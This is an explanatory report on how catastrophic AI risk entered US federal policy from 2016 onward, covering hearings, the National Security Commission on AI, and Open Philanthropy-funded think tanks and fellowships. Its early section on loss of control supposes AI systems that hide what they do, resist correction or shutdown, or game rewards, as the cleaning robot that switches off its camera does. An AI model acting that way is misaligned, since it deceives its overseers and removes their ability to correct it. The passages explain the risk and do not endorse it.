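# How catastrophic AI risk entered United States federal policy

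## What counts as catastrophic AI risk, and how Washington takes up an issue

In October 2016 the National Science and Technology Council advised in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that worries about superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly every intellectual task) should have "little impact on current policy". Ten years later President Donald Trump announced a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026). Between those dates, a concern that had belonged mostly to a small research community reached federal reports, congressional hearings, executive orders and bills.

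The task force's name makes the contrast look a little sharper than it is. Five days before the announcement, Trump signed an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The replacements are "Super Intelligence" and "SI", as the Free Press Journal reported in *Donald Trump Announces Creation of 'Super Intelligence Task Force'*. Since September 2026, "Super Intelligence" in federal usage can therefore refer to any AI, even a spam filter, so the term alone is a poor guide to what officials believe about the technology.

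### The three parts of the risk

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that AI causes or enables harm on a national or global scale, such as mass deaths or a lasting loss of human control. Existential risk is a narrower category, covering only outcomes that would end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. An engineered pandemic that killed tens of millions of people would be a catastrophe that humanity would very probably survive. The difference matters in politics because an official can take catastrophic risk seriously while finding extinction far-fetched.

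People who work on the subject usually divide it into misuse, loss of control, and war or instability between states.

Misuse means that someone uses an AI system to carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack they could not have managed without it. Would-be attackers who want to make a pathogen or nerve agent are held back largely by the need for years of training and for someone to ask when an experiment fails. The worry is that a capable model could substitute for both. In a cyber attack, the model can do more of the work itself by finding a flaw in a program and writing the code to exploit it. The main dispute is over how much a model adds to what an attacker could already learn from textbooks and a search engine, and whether lack of knowledge was the main obstacle. A model would help less if materials and hands-on laboratory skill are harder to get than information.

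Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. The argument for this risk starts with training. Developers cannot write goals directly into a model, so it may learn goals they did not want. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if nobody switches the system off, so a sufficiently capable system might hide what it is doing or resist correction. In the extreme version, AI systems also design their own successors, each better than the last, until people can no longer follow. Some skeptics doubt that trained systems will have stable goals at all. Others expect testing to reveal the warning signs while the systems are still weak enough to fix.

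AI can contribute to war or instability between states without criminal misuse or a malfunction. Armed forces that hand decisions to fast automated systems leave their commanders less time to notice a mistake. A government that expects a rival to gain a decisive lead through AI also has a reason to sabotage that rival, or to skip safety tests so it can keep up. Fear of a foreign lead can support both an agreement to slow AI development and a decision to speed it up.

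The parts overlap in practice. An AI agent that breaks into a power grid might be following a criminal's instructions, disobeying its operator or working for a foreign army. The blackout would look much the same in each case, but the remedies differ: restricting who can use the model in the first case, changing how developers train and contain it in the second, and deterring the state behind it in the third.

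### Why present harms compete with it

AI already causes other harms. Lenders and employers have used systems that treat some groups unfairly, scammers use cloned voices, and workers lose tasks or whole jobs to automation. The 2016 White House report gave these subjects much more space than superintelligence, and its summary dealt with fairness, accountability and the risk of a wider wage gap.

The two sets of concerns are logically compatible, but they compete for limited committee hearing days and agency staff. People who put present harms first point out that these harms have identifiable victims and fall under existing laws on discrimination and fraud. Many of them add that talk of doomsday advertises how powerful the companies' products are and draws attention from what those products do now. The usual reply is that a court can compensate a borrower whom a bank wrongly refused, but no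 remedy is available after a catastrophe. On this view, precautions have to come before the kind of evidence that regulators wait for in other areas.

A more practical disagreement underlies this one, over whether the same policies would serve both purposes. The National Science and Technology Council thought they largely would, and that tackling today's security, privacy and safety problems was the best preparation for speculative ones. That is plausible for computer security but less so elsewhere. An auditor looking for bias in a lending system can examine decisions the system has already made, but testers have to find out whether a model would help someone build a weapon before it is released, and they may need classified knowledge to judge its answers. Weapons testing therefore requires different people from a bias audit, and usually a different agency.

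### Committees, hearings and witnesses

Congress divides its work among more than 200 committees and subcommittees, according to *Committee Types and Roles* (2025) by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff. Each committee has a jurisdiction, the set of subjects it may act on for its chamber. Senate rules define these subjects as broad policy areas, so more than one committee can have jurisdiction over parts of the same topic, as Oleszek (2021) explains in *Committee Jurisdiction and Referral in the Senate*. The Senate still normally sends a bill to a single committee, chosen by the subject that "predominates" in the text, which is generally the one covered at greatest length. For instance, a bill mainly about federal forests goes to the Energy and Natural Resources Committee, while one mainly about private forests goes to the Agriculture Committee.

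On a subject as broad as AI, this gives whoever drafts the bill a good deal of power. A bill mostly about commercial products will go to a different committee from one mostly about weapons. Earlier referrals also guide later ones, so a committee that receives a subject tends to keep it. Oleszek quotes Senator Howard Cannon, who complained in 1977 that committees were adding amendments outside their own field to bills so that they could claim the subject afterwards. The U.S. Senate's *Frequently Asked Questions about Committees* acknowledges that measures often cross committee boundaries. The rules allow several committees to share a bill, but Oleszek describes this as rare.

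More congressional committees can hold a hearing on AI than can send an AI bill to the floor, because a committee's power to investigate can extend beyond its power to legislate. Standing committees monitor federal agencies, sometimes in areas that cross committee jurisdictions, and either chamber can create a select committee to study an emerging issue that doesn't fit within an existing committee's jurisdiction.

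A hearing is a session, normally public, in which committee members gather information. The Congressional Research Service's *Types of Committee Hearings* (2026) distinguishes four types. Legislative hearings gather material for a bill, which may not have been written yet. Oversight hearings review how agencies carry out policy. Investigative hearings usually concern alleged wrongdoing, and their witnesses more often appear under subpoena and oath. Confirmation hearings examine the president's nominees. A committee that schedules a hearing signals that it thinks the subject deserves its time, but it has no obligation to do anything further, such as draft a bill or vote on one already before it.

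Witnesses can testify only if they are invited. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026) describes the usual process, in which committee staff identify prospective witnesses and often interview them before the chair sends a formal letter. Committees generally try to hear a range of views, but they may invite only one side. Minority-party senators can call their own witnesses for at least one day if most of the committee's minority members ask to, except on the Appropriations Committee. The Congressional Research Service describes a similar right in the House. Senators seldom invoke the rule formally because the two parties usually agree on the witness list.

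Most people invited to testify accept, since a hearing lets them publicize their views and a committee can subpoena those who refuse. The chair may also arrange the lineup for effect, adding a celebrity to attract press coverage or scheduling one expert after another so that the second can answer the first. Testimony from several worried scientists is therefore weak evidence of what scientists in general think, and much better evidence of whom the members and their staff had met and wanted the public to hear.

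### Executive orders, statutes and the defense bill

An executive order is a written directive from the president. It has legal force only if it rests on the president's own powers under Article II of the Constitution or on a power delegated by Congress (Richards 2021, *Executive Orders*). Usually, the Office of Management and Budget circulates a draft to the agencies concerned, Justice Department lawyers check its legality, and the president signs it, but presidents have issued significant orders without following this process. A statute requires both chambers of Congress to pass identical text, and then either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

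An executive order is quicker to issue than a statute but easier to undo. A new president can revoke it, and Congress can cancel its legal effect if it relied on power that Congress had delegated. Only Congress can repeal a statute, though a court can strike it down. Orders also work better on agencies than on companies. A president can sign an order that changes the name the whole executive branch uses for a technology, but needs a law that grants the power to demand a private developer's test results. If the president relies on an old law, a court may have to decide whether it grants that power.

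Because ordinary bills often stall, members of Congress look for one that will pass. The National Defense Authorization Act, or NDAA, sets military policy each year and authorizes military spending, but separate appropriations bills provide the money. The act for fiscal year 2025 marked the 64th year in a row that Congress had enacted a defense authorization, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), and its final text had 794 pages of policy provisions and authorizations. Lawyers and reporters generally treat the bill as "must pass", as Chuzi (2020) notes in *Defense Lawmaking*. Because of that reputation, members add unrelated measures to it. Other House committees can agree to waive their review of the bill, and their measures are then included in it, sometimes as separate divisions.

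A provision in one chamber's version of the NDAA may not become law. Negotiators from the House and Senate, mostly members of the two Armed Services Committees, reconcile the versions, and their joint statement lists the provisions they dropped under a separate heading. News that an AI measure is "in the NDAA" can therefore mean that it is law or that it is only in one chamber's version and may soon be dropped.

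An Armed Services Committee can also use the report that accompanies its version of the bill to direct an official to take some action by a fixed date. Such language is not legally binding, but the Congressional Research Service observes that agency officials generally treat it as a mandate. It may be enough for an advocate who wants a study or a briefing rather than a new law.

### Reports that the government pays for

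Congress often requires agencies to study a problem, describe what they have done or submit a plan, as the Congressional Research Service's *Congressionally Mandated Reports* explains. The U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Congressionally Mandated Reports* defines such reports as those that a statute requires agencies to submit to Congress or its committees. An agency can also order a study on its own. In both cases the agency ordinarily pays from its budget, whether its own employees do the work or it hires an outside firm or research institute. Congress sometimes goes further and creates a commission, a temporary body that gives independent advice and reports to Congress.

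When a federal agency pays outside authors for a report, their conclusions do not become government policy, and the agency may reject every recommendation. Headlines often blur this by changing "a report for the State Department" to "the State Department warns". A think tank report funded by a foundation is a separate case because the government did not pay for it, even if an official requested it and federal staff read it closely. To judge whether any such document reflects government policy, it helps to know who requested it, who paid for it, who wrote it and whether any official adopted its recommendations.

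### Why an issue rises when it does

These procedures don't explain why officials take up an issue when they do. Officials know of far more problems than they can work on, and they don't get to most of them for years. The best-known explanation of the timing is in political scientist John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which drew on interviews with people in and around the federal government who worked on health and transportation.

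Kingdon described three streams that flow more or less separately. In the problem stream, a condition that people had put up with becomes something they think government should fix, often because of a disaster or a striking statistic. The policy stream consists of proposals, which specialists in agencies, universities and interest groups draft and revise for years, whether or not anyone in power is interested. The political stream includes elections, the public mood and pressure from organized interests. Occasionally the three come together and open what Kingdon called a policy window. Windows close quickly, so policy entrepreneurs matter a great deal. These are people who put time, money and reputation into a proposal and have it ready when a window opens.

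Oil spills show how this works. Congress had argued for more than a decade over who should pay to clean them up. It had draft bills but could not agree on one, and one of the main obstacles was preemption, the question of whether a federal law should override stricter state laws. In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Public anger made further delay hard to defend, and in August 1990 President George H. W. Bush signed the Oil Pollution Act, which let states impose their own liability. The spill explains why the law passed when it did, but much of its content came from the earlier years of argument.

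Political scientists have found two relevant faults in the model. The streams may not be very separate, since the people who publicize a problem often also draft the solution and cultivate the politicians. The model is also easy to apply in hindsight, because anyone can find a window behind a law that has already passed. The model is safer to use as a set of questions about what had just changed, whose proposals were already written and which politicians stood to gain.

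Catastrophic AI risk differs from the pattern in one respect. A tanker on a reef is clear evidence of a problem, but people who wanted the government to act on AI hoped it would do so before any comparable disaster. They therefore had to persuade officials with forecasts, expert warnings, test results and smaller incidents, which all leave far more room to disagree about whether there is a problem at all.

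## 2014 to 2021: first mentions in federal documents

By 2016 the best-known warnings about advanced AI came from a book, an open letter, and remarks by Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that people might be unable to correct a machine far more capable than themselves, so they would have to work out how to control it before they built it. In October 2014 Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that developing AI was like "summoning the demon", as The Daily Dot reported. That December Hawking, a physicist, told the BBC that full AI could end the human race. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial". The letter was mild and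 did not mention extinction, and many AI researchers signed it.

### The White House report of 2016

The first detailed federal response came from the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the executive branch. In May 2016 it set up a subcommittee on machine learning and AI, with members from 20 departments and agencies, including the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency. The White House science office held five public workshops that spring and summer, which more than 2,000 people attended. It also asked for written comments. The White House (2016) published the 161 responses in September. Most commenters who addressed regulation thought broad rules on AI research would be unwise at that stage.

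People who worked on long-term safety took part in this process. In 2016, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to keep superintelligent AI under control, published *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, which covered the public comments on the subject and the resulting report. One of the five workshops, in Pittsburgh, was specifically about safety and control.

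In the October report, the council defined general AI as a future system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. It saw a "broad chasm" between such a system and existing ones, which could each do only one kind of task. It agreed with what it took to be the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI was at least decades away. In their cover letter, the president's science adviser and chief technology officer called human-level AI "very unlikely" within 20 years.

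The evidence in the report was less settled than the cover letter's "very unlikely" suggested. The council cited a survey of AI researchers, co-written by Bostrom, in which half the respondents thought general AI at least 50 percent likely by 2040, four years after the end of the cover letter's 20-year period. The council had reasons to discount such forecasts. One review of 95 predictions made between 1950 and 2012 had found that most put general AI about 20 years away, regardless of when they were made. Another study had found that technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead were rarely more accurate than a coin toss. But this poor record is an equally good reason to doubt a confident forecast that general AI is very unlikely.

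The report described how AI systems might design ever more intelligent successors, leaving people without control of their destiny "at best" and "extinct at worst". The council attributed this fear to science fiction and "some influential industry leaders", and the more hopeful view, of AI as a safe assistant and teammate, to "many researchers". A reader could easily have concluded that no scientists shared the fear.

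The council argued that these concerns should carry little weight in current policy because the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near term whether or not the fears were justified. In either case, it should tackle present problems and pay for research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. This allowed 20 agencies to agree on a policy without having to reach a shared view of superintelligence.

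The argument holds only if the two sets of policies overlap almost completely and the government notices in time if they begin to diverge. The first condition was doubtful even in 2016. The council recommended a steady increase in funding for AI research, and unclassified work had received about $1.1 billion in 2015. Someone who thought the fears justified would have wanted to know how much of the increase would go to controlling AI systems and how much to making them more powerful.

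The council recommended that its subcommittee watch for milestones on the way to general AI and report them to senior officials, that the government also watch for them abroad, and that companies warn the government when one was close. Researchers had suggested several kinds of milestone, including a robot that could do all the routine housework a person can, and a program that learned to translate English into Spanish and could then quickly pick up Chinese-to-French translation or write poetry in Russian. Large language models came close to the language milestone within about four years. But the recommendations did not oblige companies to tell the government anything, and the council noted that monitoring would get harder if competition made the laboratories more secretive. The administration that was supposed to carry out the recommendations left office three months after the council made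 them.

The safety researchers had more success with practical engineering problems. Several workshop speakers referred to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper whose first author, Dario Amodei, later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Amodei spoke in Pittsburgh, and the council quoted the paper at length. Its running example is a cleaning robot that may switch off its own camera if its designers reward it for seeing no mess, or knock over a vase if they reward it for speed. These are small cases of a machine pursuing a goal its makers did not intend, which is also the starting point of the argument that people could lose control of AI. The report presents them as engineering problems, far from the passage on extinction, and they led to a recommendation that AI and safety professionals build a mature field of AI safety engineering.

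Some critics thought the council had played the subject down. Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, objected to a line saying that many people had compared the promise of AI to that of mobile computing. He thought the right comparison was with the first appearance of life and the evolution of the human brain. He suspected that the officials knew this and had chosen a tamer comparison to avoid alarming the public.

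### Congress asks about Skynet

On November 30, 2016, seven weeks after the report came out, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, chaired what he called the first congressional hearing on AI. The Senate Commerce Committee's Subcommittee on Space, Science, and Competitiveness held the hearing, titled "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence." The Computing Research Association's *Senate Committee Examines the "Dawn of Artificial Intelligence"* (2016) lists four witnesses: Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, Andrew Moore of Carnegie Mellon University, Steve Chien of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. None of them was known for arguing that AI might cause a catastrophe. According to Gizmodo, Horvitz had told the BBC in 2015 that he did not think people would lose control of AI.

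Cruz's opening statement, reproduced in full in his office's *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, was about economic growth and foreign competition. He warned that ceding leadership in AI to China, Russia or other governments could harm national security. He first mentioned loss of control during the questions, when he asked whether anyone knew "when Skynet goes online", a reference to the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. He also asked whether Musk was right to compare developing AI to summoning a demon.

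The witnesses agreed that there was no imminent threat. Moore called existing systems "idiot savants", and Brockman put general AI "ten to a hundred years away", according to The Register's *American supremacy, space, liability, funding, openness* (2016). Horvitz thought Hollywood had exaggerated the danger, but according to Route Fifty (2016), he also thought it would help to settle some basic matters early, such as how to stop systems from changing their own programming. All four thought it was time to start thinking about long-term risk.

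Other subjects took up more of the hearing. Inverse reported that Senator Bill Nelson, a Florida Democrat, asked what the country would do if a whole occupation suddenly disappeared. Moore told the senators that the shortage of trained people kept him awake at night.

Brockman had an unusual position on the panel because OpenAI was then a nonprofit co-chaired by Musk. His written testimony, *Statement of Greg Brockman*, was nonetheless cautious and did not discuss extinction or superintelligence. He compared AI to the internet, whose designers had treated security as an afterthought, and urged developers to consider safety from the start. He asked the government to measure and forecast progress in AI, hold public contests, and spend more on basic research. He also argued that the United States had to lead in developing AI.

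In 2017, Elon Musk took his warning about AI to the National Governors Association (Scharping, 2017, *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors*). On June 26, 2018, two House Science subcommittees held a hearing whose stated purposes included understanding the difference between narrow and general AI. Representative Barbara Comstock, a Virginia Republican who was presiding, quoted Musk's claim that AI was a fundamental risk to civilization and asked whether people might one day lose control of machines they had made (House Science Committee, 2018, *Artificial Intelligence*). She found the idea far-fetched, placed general AI decades away, and said her constituents worried more about privacy, cybersecurity and jobs.

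In his written testimony for that hearing, Brockman argued that general AI might come sooner than most people expected. He defined it as systems able to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. His main evidence was that the computing power used in the largest training runs had been doubling every 3.5 months. It had grown about 300,000-fold in six years, while the usual improvement in chips would have produced a 12-fold increase. He said nobody should be confident that this growth wouldn't be enough to produce general AI, though he did not claim that it would be.

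He also told the committee that nobody knew how hard it would be to make such systems act on their operators' values, and that a military race to build them would pressure governments to deploy a system before anyone had checked that it was safe. He recommended only better measurement of AI progress and groundwork for international coordination, neither of which required a new law.

### The National Security Commission on AI

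Congress gave much more weight to competition with China than to Brockman's warning about a race. In the NDAA for fiscal year 2019, enacted in August 2018, it created the 15-member National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Members of Congress and the secretaries of defense and commerce chose the commissioners, according to The Washington Times (2021). Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair.

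Horvitz, Moore and Chien became commissioners, but Brockman, the fourth witness from the 2016 hearing, did not. Jason Matheny had the closest ties of any commissioner to the study of catastrophic risk. He had worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, then led a federal intelligence research agency, and later founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank.

Other commissioners came from Oracle, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which all had a commercial interest in federal spending on computing. Critics saw a conflict of interest, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, sued to get the commission's records and open its meetings. In 2020 a federal judge ruled that the commission had to comply with the law on open meetings.

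Congress had largely settled the commission's approach before it met. NSCAI's *Final Report* describes the commission's task as recommending ways to "advance the development" of AI for national security and defense. The executive director described the mission as keeping the American advantage in AI. The law also required the commission to consider the risks of military AI, including escalation, but a body with that mission was unlikely to propose that the United States slow its development of AI.

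The final report, published in March 2021, reflected the commission's mandate. The commissioners wrote that the United States "must win the AI competition" with China, which they considered the first rival since the Second World War to threaten American technological dominance. According to VentureBeat, they called $40 billion for AI research a "modest down payment" and expected the government eventually to spend hundreds of billions.

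The commission took two of the three parts of catastrophic risk seriously, misuse and war. It warned that AI could speed up cyberattacks and help someone engineer a more lethal pathogen. It also feared that automated systems on opposing sides might escalate a crisis faster than leaders could respond. It wanted the United States to state publicly that only humans could authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. It opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, partly because it doubted that those two countries would obey one.

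The commission gave far less attention to loss of control, which it covered in a short passage of a report of more than 700 pages. It recognized that more general AI could bring sudden leaps in capability and new risks, and advised the government to monitor progress and invest in keeping systems aligned with human goals and values. This went a little further than the council had in 2016, because the commission treated alignment as something that might need new policy.

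NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021) includes a chapter on testing, "Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems." The commission was mainly concerned with whether soldiers and intelligence analysts could rely on the systems their agencies bought. It wanted agencies to test these systems before and after putting them into use, with standards and tools from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Such testing can reveal an unreliable target-recognition program, but it does not cover a private company's general-purpose model that no agency has bought. The commission did not propose that companies with such models show the government their test results or stop development at any level of capability.

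### A subject without an office

By 2021, most officials who had written or spoken about general AI thought it was decades away. They expected AI to matter a great deal for jobs, privacy and military power, and they worried about falling behind China. Few denied that a catastrophe was possible, but they thought there was plenty of time, and the experts they had invited mostly agreed.

No committee had a particular reason to take up catastrophic AI risk. After Cruz's hearing on space and competitiveness, a Senate Commerce subcommittee on communications held a hearing on AI in December 2017, published as *Digital Decision-Making* (2019), and a House Oversight subcommittee on information technology examined AI in *Game Changers* (2018). The House Science Committee held a hearing on AI's social and ethical implications in June 2019. Each could examine the part of AI closest to its own work, but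 general AI did not yet exist as a product, weapon or federal program that any of them already oversaw. There was also no draft bill on catastrophic risk for a committee to consider.

In January 2021 the White House opened the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Office to coordinate federal research and help keep the United States ahead in AI. The law that created the office was part of the NDAA for fiscal year 2021, which Congress enacted over President Trump's veto. No agency had a program or a budget line for catastrophic AI risk. The National Security Commission had discussed parts of the subject, but it closed in October 2021, and several of its staff moved to a new nonprofit that Schmidt funded to continue the commission's work on competition with China.

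## 2019 to 2023: think tanks, fellowships and the money behind them

No federal agency had a budget line for catastrophic AI risk. The largest early funder of work on the subject was Open Philanthropy, a private foundation whose money came mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It had close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do the most good they can per dollar or per hour. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces the movement to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded a pledge to give at least 10 percent of one's income to effective charities. Many members came to think that preventing an AI catastrophe was among the best uses of money. From 2019, Open Philanthropy spent heavily on people who would advise Washington about the risk.

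### How a grant becomes advice

The foundation starts by funding a think tank, or a fellowship program that pays people to work in policy jobs for a year or two. The program picks applicants who know about AI or biotechnology and teaches them how Washington works, including how to write for officials. It then introduces them to offices that are short of technical staff. An office that accepts a fellow gets a full-time worker without paying the salary.

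From then on the fellow does ordinary staff work. Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship* lists the tasks of a fellow in Congress, which include researching technology policy, drafting legislation, preparing for hearings and building coalitions. In an executive agency, a fellow might edit policy documents and brief senior officials.

Offices accept these offers because they are short of AI expertise. Irwin (2026), in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer*, reported that as late as October 2026 no member of the House seemed to directly employ anyone who worked only on AI. In most offices, one person handles AI along with several other subjects. Technical knowledge usually comes from committee staff, who write briefings that each member's staff adapt to the member's priorities.

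A fellow probably has the most influence early in this process. A senator with ten minutes to prepare for a hearing may read one memo and ask questions that someone else wrote. If the memo's writer thinks the main danger is a model that could help someone make a pathogen, the senator is more likely to ask about that than about unfair lending software. But fellows cannot vote or schedule hearings, and their supervisors can rewrite or discard anything they produce. Readers can seldom tell from a bill's final text who wrote the first draft, so claims about a fellow's influence are hard to prove or rule out.

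### A think tank at Georgetown

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended a five-year, $55 million grant to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Georgetown described it as the country's largest center for AI and policy in *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown*. Two more grants in 2021, of $8 million and $38.9 million, brought the total to about $102 million.

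Open Philanthropy explained its reasons in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. It expected calls for government action on AI to become more frequent as the technology improved, and it thought the details of that action could matter a great deal. It also thought national security officials cared too much about technological superiority. On this point it followed Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, who had argued that a country can be ahead of its rivals and still suffer accidents or end up in a war that nobody planned. The foundation feared that a single-minded race for superiority would make both more likely.

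In the same document, Open Philanthropy worried that heavy regulation of AI "could be premature and might be harmful at this time", and that CSET might lead to such regulation by drawing attention to the subject. It also acknowledged that the benefits and risks of advanced AI were still speculative, so it might be too early to give officials useful advice. These concerns count against later portrayals of the funder as set on regulation from the start.

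CSET planned to track foreign technology, write reports and briefings for officials, and train people for important policy jobs. Its founding team came largely from government and security studies. William Hannas had been the lead China science analyst at a Central Intelligence Agency unit that studies public sources. Helen Toner, the director of strategy, had come from Open Philanthropy. Ben Buchanan, a faculty fellow who studied cybersecurity, later advised the Biden White House on AI.

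The foundation considered the center's first director, Jason Matheny, unusually important, and said it would have to reconsider its support if he left. Matheny, a member of the National Security Commission on AI, joined the White House in 2021, but the foundation still made the $38.9 million grant that August.

### Jason Matheny's route to RAND

Matheny had described this kind of career in 2017, when he worked for the federal intelligence research agency IARPA. He told an audience of effective altruists that government jobs were "low-hanging fruit" for them and that even fairly junior staff could "wield incredible influence". He also recommended work at think tanks and government contractors. Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force* quotes a former Defense Department official who called the result a deliberate infiltration of government. The speech does show that Matheny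 wanted people who shared his values to have influence, but members of many movements, including environmentalists and free-market economists, have followed similar advice. It was more unusual for one donor to pay for so many of the steps.

Matheny led White House policy on technology and national security (RAND, *Jason Matheny*, 2023). In July 2022 he became president of RAND, a nonprofit research organization that does much of its work for federal agencies. Open Philanthropy then gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023, which Matheny used to start a training program in technology policy and a research fund (Good Ventures, *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*). It gave another $10.5 million that October (Open Philanthropy, *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*) and $2.5 million in May 2025 (Good Ventures, *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives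 (2025)*).

RAND takes in several hundred million dollars a year, so these sums were a small part of its budget. They mattered more than their size suggests because Matheny could spend them at his own discretion. He could fund research on questions that no agency had yet asked, which federal contracts don't usually pay for.

### The Horizon fellowship

The Horizon Institute for Public Service grew out of a hiring problem at CSET. Remco Zwetsloot, a political scientist who had briefly been a contractor at OpenAI, helped recruit the center's first staff. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy for *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that applicants who understood the technology often had no policy experience and were risky to hire. Few programs existed to train them. Zwetsloot had never run a nonprofit, so Open Philanthropy agreed to host a fellowship on a trial basis, and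 the plan was for it to become independent later.

In January 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended $2,869,940 for the first group of fellows. News reports often call this first $2.9 million Horizon's seed funding, though the program still carried the foundation's name at the time. The money supported 15 fellows and covered the program's running costs, and some of it went to the host organizations. Ten of the 15 went to think tanks and other nonprofits, including two at the Brookings Institution and one at CSET. Three joined executive agencies. The other two went to the Senate, one to the office of Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and one to the Commerce Committee's space and science subcommittee, the successor to the panel that held the 2016 hearing on AI.

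Horizon's later funding was much larger. Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, gave it $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

Applicants answer written questions, go through interviews and reference checks, and do a short paid work test, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). In 2023, those selected trained part-time for about ten weeks before interviewing with possible hosts. Horizon makes introductions, but the fellow and the host choose each other, and nearly everyone finds a place. Horizon pays the salary and benefits, and the host directs the work. In 2023, most fellows earned $105,000 a year and recent graduates earned $70,000. A newer notice at Rutgers lists a range from $78,000 to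 more than $190,000.

The fellowship's effects can last well beyond the one or two years that Horizon funds. Every fellow who had finished the program stayed in policy or public service, according to Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favorable assessment written for donors. If that continues, the fellowship's main effect will be to produce a generation of mid-career officials who first learned about policy through Horizon.

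### The Politico investigation

Politico made the arrangement widely known in October 2023. Its reporter Brendan Bordelon found that Open Philanthropy's money was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) recounted his findings for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*.

The fellows were well placed to influence AI law. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer was leading the Senate's work on AI with three colleagues, Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. Each of the three had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat who was working on a plan to license AI developers, also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee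 and the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security. Lazzaro traced the legal basis for the placements to the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets nonprofits pay people who work in federal offices.

Critics alleged a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had ties to companies that Congress might regulate. It had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, when OpenAI was still a nonprofit, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, accused the AI industry of "inserting its staffers into Congress" to help write its own rules, in remarks that the Washington Examiner later quoted. His accusation overstates the link, since Horizon is not an AI company and most of its fellows were not on loan from one. But a senator's constituents could reasonably want to know that a donor with money in Anthropic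 was indirectly paying for advice on AI law.

The dispute was sharpest over licensing. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told Politico that limits on who could build risky AI would favor the companies already leading the field. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that the rules would instead put costs on companies with vast resources, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and exempt start-ups and academics building less dangerous systems.

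Each of them could be right about a different group of companies. A rule that covers only the largest models doesn't affect a small company while it stays small. But a start-up that wants to challenge OpenAI has to cross the threshold eventually, and the cost of a license would then be a greater burden for it than for a company with thousands of employees. Levine's answer therefore holds for most businesses that use AI, but is weaker for the few that might compete with the leaders.

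Zwetsloot told the Chronicle of Philanthropy that he had run the project independently and that Open Philanthropy was "really hands-off". He said Horizon took no policy positions and refused money from donors who wanted particular policy outcomes. He also said some people who had worked for large AI companies were quite critical of them. Horizon's other donors included the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund. Fellows also worked on issues with little connection to extinction risk, such as auditing AI tools for equity, and one had helped run the government's program of free COVID tests and masks.

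These are good answers to the charge that the foundation was giving orders, and neither Lazzaro nor the Examiner describes a case of it telling a fellow what to write. The answers deal less completely with how fellows were selected. The foundation's call for the 2023 fellows sought people interested in the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology, or with relevant experience or expertise. A program that recruits from that group can change the mix of concerns among the people who write memos in Washington without imposing views on anyone.

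### RAND and the 2023 executive order

On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that, among other things, required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government. That December, Bordelon reported in Politico that RAND had played a key part in drafting the order. According to the Washington Examiner, Matheny had said at an internal meeting in October that RAND's analyses informed "a key executive action expected from the White House next week".

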